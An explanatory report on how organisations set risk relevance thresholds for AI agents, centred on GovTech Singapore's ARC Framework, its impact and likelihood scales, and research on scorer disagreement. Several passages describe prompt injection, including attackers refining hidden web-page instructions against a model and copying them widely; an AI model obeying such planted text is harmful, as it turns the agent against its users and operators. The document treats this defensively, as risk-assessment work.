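# Risk relevance criteria for agentic AI systems and how risk appetite sets them

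## What a risk relevance criterion is and where it sits in risk management

A risk relevance criterion is a rule an organisation uses to decide which of the risks it has listed for an AI agent it must address. Usually the rule is a minimum score for impact (how bad the consequence would be) and for likelihood (how probable it is). The organisation should set this threshold to fit its risk appetite, which is the amount and type of risk it is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. Risk managers applied such rules to other hazards long before anyone deployed AI agents, but the need for them is more pressing with agents because the lists of risks get long.

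Even a single coding agent can have a long list of relevant risks. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, describe a hypothetical agent called Vibe Coder. A user with no technical training tells it in plain language what a web app should do. The agent writes the code, runs it, shows a preview and, if the user is satisfied, puts the app on a staging server, a test environment that customers don't use. Khoo, Foo and Lee then check the agent against a risk register, which is an organisation's list of the risks it has identified, each with its source, scores and controls. They count 48 entries that apply. These include obvious risks, such as deleting a database table or running code with a security hole, and less obvious ones, such as following instructions hidden in a web page (prompt injection), reproducing copyrighted text, or severely slowing a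 database with inefficient queries.

Nobody can give 48 risks equal attention, and some of them hardly matter on a test server. Deletion of data does, by the scores in the example: 3 out of 5 for impact, since the app never reaches production, and 4 out of 5 for likelihood, since the commercial coding tool Replit had already failed in this way. The imaginary company acts on any risk that reaches 3 on both scales. That leaves 25 of the 48. (The counts are only illustrative. The register printed with the paper has 46 entries in all, so the 48 presumably come from a different version of it.)

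Each risk judged relevant creates work. For the risk that an agent deletes files, the work includes withholding write access unless the agent strictly needs it, requiring a person's approval for destructive changes, and keeping old versions of files. An organisation with dozens of agents repeats this work for each one, and again whenever one changes. In *Introducing the ARC Framework*, GovTech Singapore, the government technology agency where Khoo and Foo work, argues for a lighter procedure because a team can study one system in depth, but not every deployment, configuration change and new capability.

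### The vocabulary, and where the standards disagree

An agentic system is software in which one or more AI models plan and use tools over several steps to reach a goal. A tool here is anything that lets a model query or affect the world outside itself, such as a search engine, a file system or a payment service.

The usual starting point for defining risk is ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard known as ISO 31000. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be good or bad. People who govern agents nearly always mean bad effects, and a relevance criterion only makes sense for those. ISO defines likelihood as the chance of something happening, expressed in words or numbers. For agents, it helps to state the period or number of actions a likelihood refers to, because a failure that occurs once in ten thousand tasks may be rare for one agent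 but happen daily for an agent that handles far more tasks.

A control is a measure that lowers the likelihood or impact of a risk. ISO defines the term more broadly, as a measure that "maintains and/or modifies" risk, and warns that controls may not have the intended or assumed effect. Inherent risk is the risk before accounting for controls, and residual risk is the risk that remains after them. Banks make the same distinction in different terms. The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), written by an international body that works on financial regulation, uses the terms gross exposures and net exposures after "mitigants".

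Three more terms describe how much risk an organisation can or will bear. Risk capacity is the most it could lose and still function. Suppose that for a retailer this is $5 million. The retailer might express its risk appetite as a willingness to lose up to $200,000 a year through its customer-service agents. A risk tolerance is a measurable limit within which one particular risk may vary before someone must act. For example, the retailer might tell its support manager to suspend automatic refunds in any week when mistaken refunds exceed $3,000.

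Other sources use these terms differently. The Financial Stability Board avoids "tolerance" because writers give it slightly different meanings. It uses "risk limits" instead, which divide the overall appetite among business lines and categories of risk. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, keeps the term in *Risk Appetite vs. Risk Tolerance*: the board approves an appetite, and managers use tolerance to measure whether exposure stays within it. Other writers use "tolerance" for the most risk an organisation can bear, which was called capacity in the retailer example. So when a company says it has set a threshold "at our risk tolerance", it may mean the level at which managers should respond or the most risk the company can bear, and readers need to check which meaning it intends.

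Definitions of risk capacity also vary. Under the Financial Stability Board's definition, a bank reaches its capacity when taking more risk would breach regulatory requirements or its obligations to depositors and other customers, which can happen well before it runs out of money. This seems the better model for agents that act on other people's accounts or data, because an organisation using them may breach a duty before it reaches a financial limit.

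The 2018 edition of ISO 31000 defines eight terms, but not appetite, tolerance, capacity or residual risk; ISO defines appetite in a separate vocabulary. The standard's closest concept to a relevance criterion is the broader one of risk criteria. ISO's marked-up comparison of the 2009 and 2018 editions shows that the earlier one defined these as the "terms of reference against which the significance of a risk is evaluated". The 2018 edition dropped the definition but kept the step of defining risk criteria. A relevance criterion is one of several risk criteria that an organisation may need. ISO has a third edition in committee draft, so the wording may change again.

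A deeper difference is that the Financial Stability Board defines appetite as an aggregate, the total level and types of risk that an institution will assume, while a relevance criterion usually examines risks one at a time. The enterprise risk framework of COSO, an American committee that publishes widely used guidance on risk and internal control, covers both levels. According to the University of Montana's *COSO ERM Framework Overview*, an organisation ranks individual risks by severity in the context of its appetite, chooses its responses, and then takes a "portfolio view" of all the risk it has assumed. A threshold on single risks covers only the ranking step, so it cannot detect when twenty small risks add up to a large one.

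### Between the score and the control

A team identifies the risks, scores them, filters them by the relevance criterion, attaches controls to those that pass, and judges the risk that remains, in that order. ISO 31000 has much the same order, with steps called identification, analysis, evaluation and treatment. It also places the defining of criteria before all four, which is useful because a team that has already seen its scores can set the threshold just above the scores of the risks it would find most awkward to fix.

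People confuse this filter with two other decisions.

Whether to deploy the system at all is a separate decision, which concerns the whole system and has to count what the organisation gains from it. LatticeFlow AI, a company that works on AI evaluation, lists a control for agents under which an organisation weighs risk against benefit before development or deployment, and it notes that a fixed workflow suits some tasks better than an agent. Benefit is not part of a relevance criterion. Vibe Coder's 25 relevant risks are things the company has to deal with if it uses Vibe Coder, and they are not an argument against using it. An agent with no relevant risks could still be a waste of money or be forbidden by law.

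A separate question is whether the residual risk is acceptable. An example in GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* shows fairly well how this differs from relevance. In it, a fact-checking system of six agents breaks a text into claims and checks them against the web and an internal knowledge base. The team scores 35 risks, and six exceed the threshold. One of these is prompt injection from malicious websites, which scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. The team adds input guardrails, filters web content and retrieves pages in a more structured way. Prompt injection is still first on the list of residual risks, because attackers keep improving their methods, so the team monitors the system's calls and outputs for anomalies. The risk's relevance meant only that the team had to act on it, and the controls did not make it acceptable.

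The second residual risk in the same example is "cascading hallucination", in which an early false statement passes through the later checking steps and contaminates the verdict. Yet a very similar register entry, in which early mistakes spread along a chain of agents that trust each other, had scored 3 for impact and 2 for likelihood, and the filter removed it. This can be seen as an inconsistency, but it also illustrates why the last step should examine the system afresh, not only the risks that survived the filter.

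GovTech Singapore provides no standard template for judging residual risk, because the judgement depends so much on the use. Organisations therefore have numbers for deciding which risks deserve attention, but only prose for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Using the relevance threshold for both decisions, so that any risk below it counts as accepted, would be a mistake, or at least a choice that somebody should make knowingly.

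### How the ARC Framework works

The Responsible AI team in GovTech Singapore's AI Practice developed the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework (GovTech Singapore, *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*). Lee, the paper's third author, is at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The paper first appeared in 2025, with a conference version in July 2026. Few organisations publish their scales, thresholds and scored examples together, so this framework is unusually easy to examine.

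Khoo and colleagues start from what an agent can do. They define a capability as an action the system can carry out autonomously with its tools and resources, such as running code, searching the internet or making payments. They prefer this to a list of tools because many products do the same thing, as search services do, and a single connector to a code repository allows many different actions. A rule for every tool would also be out of date within months. Capabilities belong to the system as a whole, so if one of its six agents can send official emails, the system has that capability.

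The developer first matches the system to a published list of capabilities. Vibe Coder has seven, including code execution, file and data management, and system management. Each capability adds its own risks from the register. Two other groups of risks apply whatever the agent does: those from its components (the language model, instructions, tools and memory) and those from its design (how the agents connect, what permissions they have and how people monitor them).

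Every entry in the register must have a source in one of these elements, a way of failing (the agent errs, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions) and a resulting harm. Khoo and colleagues also suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This screening happens before the relevance criterion is applied, and risk appetite does not set it. It keeps out speculation, but it may also prevent an undocumented failure from being scored, however cautious the organisation is.

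The developer then scores each risk for impact and likelihood, on five-point scales, in the setting where the agent will work. An invented fact may be tolerable in marketing copy but not in a legal brief. The organisation uses a threshold to decide which of the scored risks are relevant. Khoo and colleagues explain only whether appetite should raise or lower this threshold. A company that wants few relevant risks sets it high, while a conservative one sets it low and manages more risks directly. They give little guidance on the harder task of turning a statement of appetite into a particular number.

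The other example, a research agent that searches the web and writes reports, has a stricter likelihood requirement of 4. This requirement keeps 10 of 38 risks, and those 10 bring 17 controls. Both the agent and the threshold differ from the Vibe Coder example, which keeps 25 of 48 risks, so comparing the two results is not very informative. Isolating the threshold's effect would require running the same agent through both thresholds.

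Teams next consider controls for the risks that meet the relevance criterion. The controls have three levels: cardinal controls, which a team must adopt as they stand; standard controls, which it should adopt or meaningfully adapt; and best practices for high-risk systems. GovTech recommends that governance teams take a "comply-or-explain" approach, under which developers must justify any control they leave out. Last, the team assesses the residual risk and adds further measures if it is unacceptable.

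In principle, the filter applies to inherent risk, because controls come after it, but some scores in the research example already take controls into account. The risk of a compromised language model gets a likelihood of 1 because the system already uses verified models from trusted providers. The risk of unsanitised input in the system's instructions also gets 1, because delimiters already separate user text from system text. The register lists both safeguards as cardinal controls for these risks. The controls therefore lower the scores, the low scores make the risks irrelevant, and the controls are then no longer formally required. A developer could later remove the delimiters to simplify the code without violating anything in the filtered list. An organisation can avoid this by scoring risks without their controls, or by recording which controls each low score depends on.

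### Who does what

In the Financial Stability Board's scheme for banks, the board of directors approves a written statement of risk appetite. The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer help draft it and translate it into targets and constraints for the business lines. GovTech Singapore's *Implementing the ARC Framework* starts one level lower. A central AI governance team or a Chief AI Officer typically adapts the framework to local law, the sector, internal policy and the available technology. Developers then apply the adapted framework to their own systems.

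The central governance team sets the relevance criterion. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* allows 6 to 12 months for the whole adaptation and tells the team to try it on two or three varied systems first, then recalibrate if the threshold misses critical risks or flags too many trivial ones. It says the criterion should match the organisation's risk appetite, but gives the board no role in stating that appetite. This is harmless if the board has already approved an appetite that covers AI agents. Otherwise, the governance team sets the appetite when it chooses the threshold, perhaps without noticing.

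Developers influence which risks count as relevant because they supply the scores. Scoring a risk's likelihood as 2 instead of 3 can remove that risk and all its controls from their workload. Khoo and colleagues' main proposed safeguard is to have developers declare capabilities, relevant risks and controls on standard forms that the central team can validate and audit.

It is unknown how well any of this works in practice. Khoo and colleagues offer worked examples but state that the framework has not yet been evaluated empirically, and the conference version, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2026), leaves validation of the risks and controls to future work. The examples also need some care. Of the ten risks listed as retained for the research agent, two are numbered 53 and 54, although the register has only 46 entries, and the detailed scoring table in the 2025 paper marks two others as not relevant.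 The 2026 version repeats the same ten risks.

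## Scoring the impact and likelihood of an agent's failures

A relevance criterion sorts scores, so it can't be better than the scores themselves. GovTech Singapore attaches a description, or anchor, to each number on its two scales, so that one team's 3 means roughly the same as another's. It settled on five points as enough to tell risks apart without drawing teams into endless analysis. In shortened form, the anchors are:

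| Score | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Catastrophic: loss above $1 million, major and irreversible harm to people, severe breaches of regulation, or criminal liability | Very high: almost certain; a regular event in similar systems; an attacker needs only basic access |
| 4 | Severe: loss of $100,000 to $1 million, some reversible harm to people (such as a temporary effect on health), or major damage to reputation | High: likely; comparable systems have failed this way; the necessary tools are easy to get |
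| 3 | Moderate: loss of $10,000 to $100,000, minor reversible harm such as stress, or dissatisfied customers | Moderate: may happen in some circumstances; needs achievable conditions or a moderately skilled attacker |
| 2 | Minor: loss below $10,000, no harm to people, some inefficiency or frustration | Low: unlikely but possible; needs insider knowledge or a more capable attacker |
| 1 | Negligible: little or no consequence | Very low: rare; needs a freak combination of factors or extraordinary resources |

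Each step up the financial scale is a tenfold increase, so the threshold for a 5 is a hundred times the threshold for a 3. The top level has no upper limit, so a loss of $1.1 million scores the same as a loss of $500 million. GovTech Singapore tells organisations to recalibrate the scales for their own circumstances. This is necessary because a loss that scores 4 would close many small firms but barely affect a large bank.

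The likelihood anchors mix three kinds of evidence: how often a failure happens, whether it has happened elsewhere, and how much access or skill an attacker would need. These often agree, but they can support different scores. Vibe Coder's deletion of data scored 4 for likelihood because of the Replit failure, yet Khoo and colleagues add that such failures are relatively rare and hard to reproduce. Judged by frequency, the likelihood looks more like a 2.

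### What raises each score

The anchors describe outcomes, so the developer has to work out which features of an agent lead to them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (version 1.5, May 2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists features of an agent that raise the impact of a failure and features that raise its likelihood.

The first impact factor is the setting. An error matters more in a financial transaction than in a summary of an internal meeting, and more still if several critical business processes depend on the agent. Access to sensitive data also raises impact, because an agent that can read customer records can leak them, especially if its memory keeps them between sessions. Write access raises impact because it lets the agent damage a database that it could otherwise only read. IMDA also counts the breadth of the agent's tools. An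 agent that operates a computer through its screen can do almost anything a person could do there, so its worst case is much harder to bound than that of an agent with three predefined functions.

The impact of a failure also depends on whether it can be reversed. An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can rebook it, but nobody can take back an email that an outsider has already read. IMDA points out that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers an obligation, such as a contract or a sale, even when the database entry behind it is trivial to edit. The ARC scale uses reversibility only for harm to people, so deleting a database that has a good backup and deleting one that doesn't would differ on that scale only in their financial cost.

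IMDA's first likelihood factor is autonomy, because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable than one that follows a fixed procedure. Complex tasks also raise the likelihood of failure, because they have more steps and each step takes more judgement. So does exposure to untrusted content, because attackers can plant instructions in it. Web pages are riskier in this respect than an internal knowledge base that only colleagues can edit. In version 1.5, IMDA added two factors, the overall complexity of the system (for example, several agents that hand work to each other) and the use of agents that an outside vendor provides or operates.

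A company can't see how a vendor's agent works or what happens to the data, which is a reason to have less confidence in any likelihood score. It isn't a reason to raise the score, since a vendor's agent isn't necessarily more prone to error than one the company builds itself, and may well be less so. A cautious team may still raise the score because the scale has no way to record low confidence.

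Access to external systems is on both the impact and likelihood lists. An agent that sends data out can leak it or disrupt someone else's service (impact), and an agent that takes data in can pick up malicious instructions (likelihood). One design decision can therefore raise both scores, which matters when an organisation combines them.

IMDA doesn't assign numbers to these factors, so two teams can agree that an agent has write access and reads the open web but disagree about whether to score it 3 or 4. The ARC scales have numbers but include few features of the agent. It therefore seems sensible to use the two documents together and list the features beside each score to justify it.

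One of IMDA's case studies describes a company that did not consider likelihood, meaning how often an agent gets things wrong. Dayos, which automates business software, asked three questions about every type of IT support ticket before giving an agent any of them: how bad would a mistake be, could anyone undo it, and could a person realistically review each step? Password resets were rated low in severity and fully reversible, and the agent handles them alone. Human engineers still handle production deployments and security changes. Leaving out likelihood may be reasonable, because a company has few error rates to go on before launch, while its staff already know how bad and how reversible a botched password reset is.

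### Likely over what period?

The ARC likelihood scale states neither a period nor a number of actions, and the size of the resulting ambiguity is easy to calculate. If each action fails with probability p, and failures are independent of each other, the chance of at least one failure in N actions is

1 − (1 − p)^N, which for small p is close to 1 − e^(−pN).

An agent that makes a serious mistake once in a million actions and performs 2,000 actions a day will perform 730,000 actions in a year, so pN is 0.73 and the chance of at least one serious mistake is about 52%. For the same agent, the yearly chance is about 0.7% at 20 actions a day and 7% at 200, and a mistake is almost certain at 20,000. A developer who thinks about single actions would call this failure rare and score it 1, while another who thinks about the coming year might score it 3 or 4. Both scores are consistent with the scale.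 A rise in traffic can therefore make a score out of date even if nobody has changed the agent.

The same formula shows why IMDA counts the steps in a task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only about a 61% chance of getting through 50 steps without an error.

The assumption that mistakes are independent may be wrong. Agents that share a model tend to fail on the same inputs, so mistakes may come in batches. If the agent with 2,000 daily actions made its mistakes ten at a time, at the same average rate, the chance of a year with any mistake would fall from 52% to about 7%, but a year with mistakes would be much worse, with at least ten of them. The assessment of such an agent should include both the yearly probability of a mistake and the size of a typical incident.

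Estimating p is also hard. By a standard statistical rule, someone who has watched n actions without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing this way that the rate is below one in a million takes three million actions without a failure, or more than four years at 2,000 actions a day. Most likelihood scores for rare failures are therefore judgements, whatever scale is used. An organisation can still remove much of the ambiguity by writing the unit into the question, for example "at least once in the next 12 months, at the volume we expect".

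### Money and people on one ladder

The impact scale is more precise, at least about money, but it gives very different harms the same score. A loss to the company of several hundred thousand dollars and a temporary effect on somebody's health are both level 4. A death and a loss of $1.2 million are both level 5, and fifty deaths score no higher than one. An organisation that adopts the scale accepts these equivalences, and probably few boards have examined them.

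This may matter little in practice at the top of the scale, since a risk that scores 5 for impact will get attention under most rules. It matters more lower down, because the scale doesn't separate the organisation's losses from other people's. Suppose an agent wrongly takes $2,000 from a customer, who then can't pay the rent. The loss is below $10,000, so it scores 2. But the anchor for level 4 lists significant financial loss as an example of harm to people, and the loss is significant for this customer. Or suppose an agent publishes someone's home address. Nobody can reverse that, so it doesn't fit the "reversible" harms at levels 3 and 4, but it may not count as "major" either, which level 5 requires.

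Most teams would presumably pick the higher score in such cases, but GovTech Singapore doesn't tell them to. It would be clearer to give each risk two impact scores, one for losses to the organisation and one for harm to others, and use the higher one. The organisation could then set a separate threshold for each.

### Whether existing safeguards count

The likelihood scores in the ARC research example already count safeguards, and this is more than one scorer's mistake. Khoo and colleagues' guidance on likelihood lists the organisation's general physical and cyber security among the things that may make an agent harder to exploit. Their impact scores also count safeguards. A malicious tool scores only 2 for impact because each request runs in an isolated container, and a badly aligned model also scores 2, partly because a person reads and verifies its output.

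The reliance on a human reader is the weakest of these. IMDA warns that people who must constantly oversee an agent become prone to automation bias (trusting the machine by default) and alert fatigue. The research example is also inconsistent about the reader, since it gives unqualified specialist advice an impact of 4 on the grounds that users are likely to trust what the agent tells them.

Scoring every risk as if no safeguards existed leads to unhelpful results. In GovTech Singapore's fact-checking example, the risk that the agent deletes database tables scores 1 on both scales because the agent has no write access. Withholding write access is a control in the ARC catalogue, but it is also a basic feature of this system, and an organisation would learn little from scoring a hypothetical version that could delete tables. A workable rule might be to take account of features that the organisation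 can't change without building and approving a different system, but to ignore safeguards that could fail or that someone could switch off.

Without such a line, scorers who agree on every fact can still give very different scores. The research agent and the fact checker both search the web and report to a reader who could check the result. For the risk that a weak model behaves unreliably, the research agent gets 4 for impact and 4 for likelihood, while the fact checker gets 2 and 1. For the risk that early errors spread through later steps, the research agent gets 4 and 4, and the fact checker gets 3 and 2. The second gap partly reflects a real difference, since the fact checker has more cross-checking built in. The first gap seems to come mostly from assumptions. The fact checker's low impact score assumes that users will verify doubtful claims themselves, which users of the research agent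 could also do.

### Attackers change the odds

An agent's past failure rate is a fair guide to future accidents as long as the agent and its work stay the same, but it is a poor guide to attacks, because attackers choose what to try and can keep trying. Suppose an agent has read a million web pages without once obeying an instruction hidden in one of them. That record is good evidence about ordinary pages but weak evidence about a page that someone writes next month after testing fifty versions of an instruction on the same model. Once a version works, its author can copy it to a thousand pages and raise the failure rate from almost zero to a high level in a day.

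The ARC anchors allow for this in part, since they also include the access and skill an attack needs. But the skill needed falls when someone publishes a tool, and levels 4 and 5 depend heavily on precedent, so an undemonstrated attack tends to score low. In the research example, attacks that extract personal information get a 3 for likelihood because papers had shown them against language models but not yet against agents. That score reflects the published research, so new papers could soon change it.

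IMDA recommends threat modelling, in which a team works out the steps an attacker would take against the particular system. It also points to taint tracing, which maps every route untrusted data can take through the system. Both methods base the score on what an attacker could reach rather than on past attacks. For an agent that reads content from strangers, a sensible convention would be to assume that someone will attack it and score only the chance that the attack succeeds.

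### How far scorers agree

For these reasons, two careful people might score the same risk differently. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from other fields, and it suggests that such disagreement is common.

Avalanche forecasters use a five-point danger scale that describes its levels with words such as "possible" and "likely". Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked 19 of Scotland's 24 professional forecasters how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if triggering an avalanche was "likely". The answers ranged from 8 to 64. For "possible" they ranged from 2 to 50, so one forecaster's "possible" could be far more probable than another's "likely". The forecasters all had at least five years' experience and were interpreting terms from their own forecasts.

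Ebert and colleagues also found that people misjudge the steps between levels. Experts intend the scale to be roughly exponential, so that each level multiplies the danger, but recreational users read it as a series of nearly even steps. Their median estimates of the chance of triggering an avalanche were 5, 22, 50, 70 and 90 in 100 for the five levels. The forecasters did only somewhat better. The survey accepted only whole numbers up to 100, so nobody could answer "one in a thousand", which may have distorted the low end. The anchors on the ARC likelihood scale don't specify whether a step adds to the probability or multiplies it, so nobody can tell whether reading its steps as even would be a mistake.

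"Rare", the lowest rating on the ARC scale, is particularly prone to misreading. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how laypeople understand probability words. The average interpretation of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies. European drug labelling uses "rare" for side effects with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%, so even the lowest average was 70 times the top of the official range. Developers presumably understand small probabilities better than patients do, but the avalanche results suggest that expertise helps only to a limited extent.

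One remedy is to print numbers beside the words, as several bodies do, though their ranges differ. In the scales that *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares, "likely" covers 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% for the UN's climate panel and 60–90% for NATO. According to EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, showing people the conversion table for the climate panel's terms reduced their inconsistency only slightly. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) remark in *Verbal probabilities* that people often ignore such guidelines. Asking scorers for a number would avoid translating words into numbers, though they would still have to estimate it.

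Software security has a much more structured scoring method, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scorers answer eight questions about a software flaw, such as whether an attack needs a user's cooperation, and a formula turns the answers into a severity from 0 to 10. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) had 196 people who use CVSS at work score four flaws each. Participants split about 60 to 40 on whether a flaw affects components beyond the one that contains it. This held for every flaw on which the study examined that question, and the agreement statistics were close to zero. When 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again nine months later, 68% gave a different severity rating from their own earlier one.

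These figures probably overstate everyday disagreement, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose questions and flaws that experts had found troublesome. They found that years of experience made no difference to how accurately people scored. Consulting the documentation did help, but about 30% had never opened it. One participant admitted to picking an answer arbitrarily to force the overall score down to "low". This would be even easier with the ARC scales, where the scorer chooses the number directly.

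Research on AI risks from 2026 finds better agreement where the question is narrow. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three people labelled actions by AI agents as safe or unsafe. Their agreement reached 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A panel of five language models matched the human label 78.6% of the time. But labelling an action that has already happened as safe or unsafe is much easier than giving two five-point scores to something that may never happen. In *LITMUS* (2026), human annotators judged which risks apply to a given use of AI. They agreed only imperfectly, which the paper links to the subjectivity of anticipating harm.

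Clear anchors do seem to help judges agree. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) had several language models judge risks in medical answers. In four categories where the judges could look for explicit wording, such as a stated dose, agreement (alpha) was between 0.53 and 0.71. It fell to 0.31 for overconfident assertions and 0.19 for dangerous medications, which call for clinical judgement. In both of these categories, the judges disagreed about whether the problem was present about as much as about how severe it was.

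Using a language model to do the scoring changes the problem but doesn't remove it. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to eleven probability terms. The models ranked the terms in the same order as people do but gave most of them higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at 51% on average, against 37% for people. The ARC anchor for a likelihood of 2 uses the same word: "unlikely but possible". When the models were also asked for an explanation, each became more consistent with itself, but they differed more from one another. An organisation that switches models may therefore shift its scores without noticing, even if each model scores consistently.

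Results for models that score software flaws vary widely. In *Narratives Mislead* (2026), GPT-4o, now an old model, derived the right CVSS severity from bug reports in just under half of cases, while a newer model with access to tools computed every score correctly in the paper's running examples. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), a small model without special training wrote severity labels that matched its own numeric scores only 37% of the time. In *VLAI* (2025), a classifier trained for the task predicted the later official severity in about 85% of cases, and its misses were mostly by one category. A reasonable standard for a model is to agree with human raters about as well as they agree with each other, which language models grading other models' answers did in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026).

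A scoring error of one category can change whether a risk near the threshold passes. In the fact-checking example, six of 35 risks pass. If the threshold means at least 3 on both scales, another five miss it by one point on one scale, so a slightly more pessimistic scorer could pass eleven. The six that passed all score at least 4 on both scales, so they would still pass if a scorer rated them one point lower on each. Disagreement between scorers matters most for the borderline risks, and a second opinion on those alone would take little effort.

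### The ARCvisor pilot

None of these studies had people score an agent's future failures on scales like the ARC Framework's. *ARCvisor*, by Foo, Khoo and Lee, describes the closest thing, a pilot of the framework's own scoring tool. The user fills in a form about the system or links to its code. Language models then write a description and select the capabilities that apply, and a stronger model, GPT-5.1 in the published version, proposes an impact score and a likelihood score for each risk, with reasons. The user reviews and edits all of this, sets the thresholds and receives a list of controls.

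Users see the scores before they set the thresholds, which is a little unfortunate because they can tell which risks a slightly higher threshold would remove. An organisation could avoid this by having its governance team fix the thresholds before scoring begins.

For the pilot, Foo and colleagues recruited a few people from governance and engineering teams in their organisation. Participants used the tool on real systems being considered for deployment, then answered a survey. On average, they rated the tool 4.8 out of 5 for usability and 4.4 for accuracy. All agreed that it cut assessment time by more than half. One reported that it had missed one of the system's capabilities. Foo and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and plan larger studies.

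This is decent evidence that the tool is pleasant to use and that people feel it saves them work. The accuracy figure means that people who had just read a model's scores, with a plausible reason beside each one, mostly thought they looked right, not that 88% of the scores were right. The survey had no independent set of correct answers, and people who see a number first tend to stay close to it. The coverage question was whether the tool had found all the "intuitively obvious" risks, which leaves out the ones that a team most needs help to find. User satisfaction also isn't evidence that two teams would reach the same scores for the same system. Most of the CVSS users that Wunder and colleagues surveyed found CVSS useful, although most also thought that scores differ from one scorer to another.

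A trial could be more informative without involving many more people. Two teams could score the same agent separately, first without the tool and then with it, and the organisers could count how many risks both teams place on the same side of the threshold each time. The organisers could also insert a few wrong scores into the model's proposals and count how many the users correct.

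## Rules that turn scores into a decision to act

Two teams that agree on every score can still act on different risks if they apply different rules to those scores. Published frameworks for agents use four kinds of rule. The first requires action when impact and likelihood each reach a minimum. The second also requires action when the impact is severe enough, whatever its likelihood. The third multiplies the scores and requires action when the product is above a set number. Under the fourth, a single high score is enough to require action, whatever the other scores are.

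Two five-point scales allow 25 pairs of scores, and the table compares seven rules by how many of those pairs each one flags. GovTech Singapore offers the first five rules as illustrations, three for general stances and two for particular kinds of company. Impact comes first in each pair, so (5, 1) is a catastrophic but very unlikely failure.

| Rule | Pairs flagged | Flags (5, 1)? | Flags (3, 3)? | Flags (2, 5)? |
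|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative stance: both at least 3, or impact at least 4 | 13 | yes | yes | no |
| Moderate stance: both at least 3 | 9 | no | yes | no |
| Aggressive stance: impact at least 4 and likelihood at least 3, or impact 5 | 8 | yes | no | no |
| Conservative bank: impact at least 3 and likelihood at least 2 | 12 | no | yes | no |
| Technology startup: impact at least 4 and likelihood at least 2 | 8 | no | no | no |
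| Product above 9 | 10 | no | no | yes |
| Either score at least 4 | 16 | yes | no | yes |

The counts are only a rough measure of strictness, because real risks aren't spread evenly across the grid. In GovTech Singapore's fact-checking example, 22 of the 35 risks score 1 or 2 on both scales, and every rule in the table drops them.

### What each rule gives up

Under a minimum rule, a low score on one scale excludes a risk even if it scores high on the other. The moderate stance excludes a failure that could cost $5 million if its likelihood score is 2. The decision therefore depends heavily on the likelihood score, which is mostly a judgement for rare failures.

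An override removes this dependence for the worst cases by treating any risk with an impact score of 5 as relevant, however unlikely it is. This can make many risks relevant, because it is easy to imagine chains of events in which a capable agent's actions end in catastrophe. It also gives developers who want to avoid the work a reason to argue for an impact score of 4, since arguing that the failure is unlikely no longer helps them.

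A product rule lets a high score on one scale make up for a low score on the other, within limits. Acting on products above 9 flags (2, 5), a minor failure that is almost certain to occur. Even the conservative stance drops this pair, although a small loss that an agent repeats every day may well deserve attention. The product rule drops (5, 1), whose product is only 5. To catch that pair by product alone, an organisation would have to act on any product of 5 or more, which flags 17 of the 25 pairs, including (1, 5), a failure that is almost certain but has little or no consequence.

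Multiplying the scores can also misrank risks when the scales are logarithmic. Each step on the financial part of the ARC impact scale multiplies the loss by ten. If each step in likelihood also multiplied the probability by ten, then (5, 1), (4, 2), (3, 3), (2, 4) and (1, 5) would all have about the same expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability), but their products are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. Multiplying therefore ranks these risks lower the further apart their two scores are. On scales like these, adding the scores gives the right order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes a standard hazard analysis in which carmakers add the ranks from three logarithmic scales. A product above 9 happens to flag the same ten pairs as a sum of at least 7, so multiplying makes no difference at this cut-off. No cut-off on the product flags the same pairs as a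 sum of at least 6.

Organisations also need to write the rule down precisely. In its guide for developers, GovTech Singapore gives the fact checker's threshold as "3*3" and keeps only risks that score higher. This could mean a product above 9, at least 3 on each scale, or more than 3 on each scale. These readings flag 10, 9 and 4 pairs of scores respectively. All three keep the same six risks in that example, but they would give different results for a risk scored (3, 3) or (5, 2).

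### Making the rules fit together

A governance team that writes different rules for different appetites needs them to form a consistent set. Two conditions seem hard to dispute:

- A rule that flags one risk also flags every risk that is at least as bad on both scales. Otherwise, the organisation would work on a mild risk and ignore a worse one.
- A rule for a lower appetite flags everything that a rule for a higher appetite flags, and usually more. The sets of flagged pairs then nest inside one another.

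Every rule in the table meets the condition about worse risks. Only 252 of the about 34 million ways to divide the 25 pairs into flagged and unflagged meet it. But the condition doesn't determine which of two risks is worse when each is worse on one scale, as with (5, 1) and (3, 5).

GovTech Singapore's three stances fail the nesting condition. In the grid below, C, M and A mark the pairs that the conservative, moderate and aggressive stances flag.

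| | Likelihood 1 | Likelihood 2 | Likelihood 3 | Likelihood 4 | Likelihood 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact 5 | C, A | C, A | C, M, A | C, M, A | C, M, A |
| Impact 4 | C | C | C, M, A | C, M, A | C, M, A |
| Impact 3 | none | none | C, M | C, M | C, M |
| Impact 2 | none | none | none | none | none |
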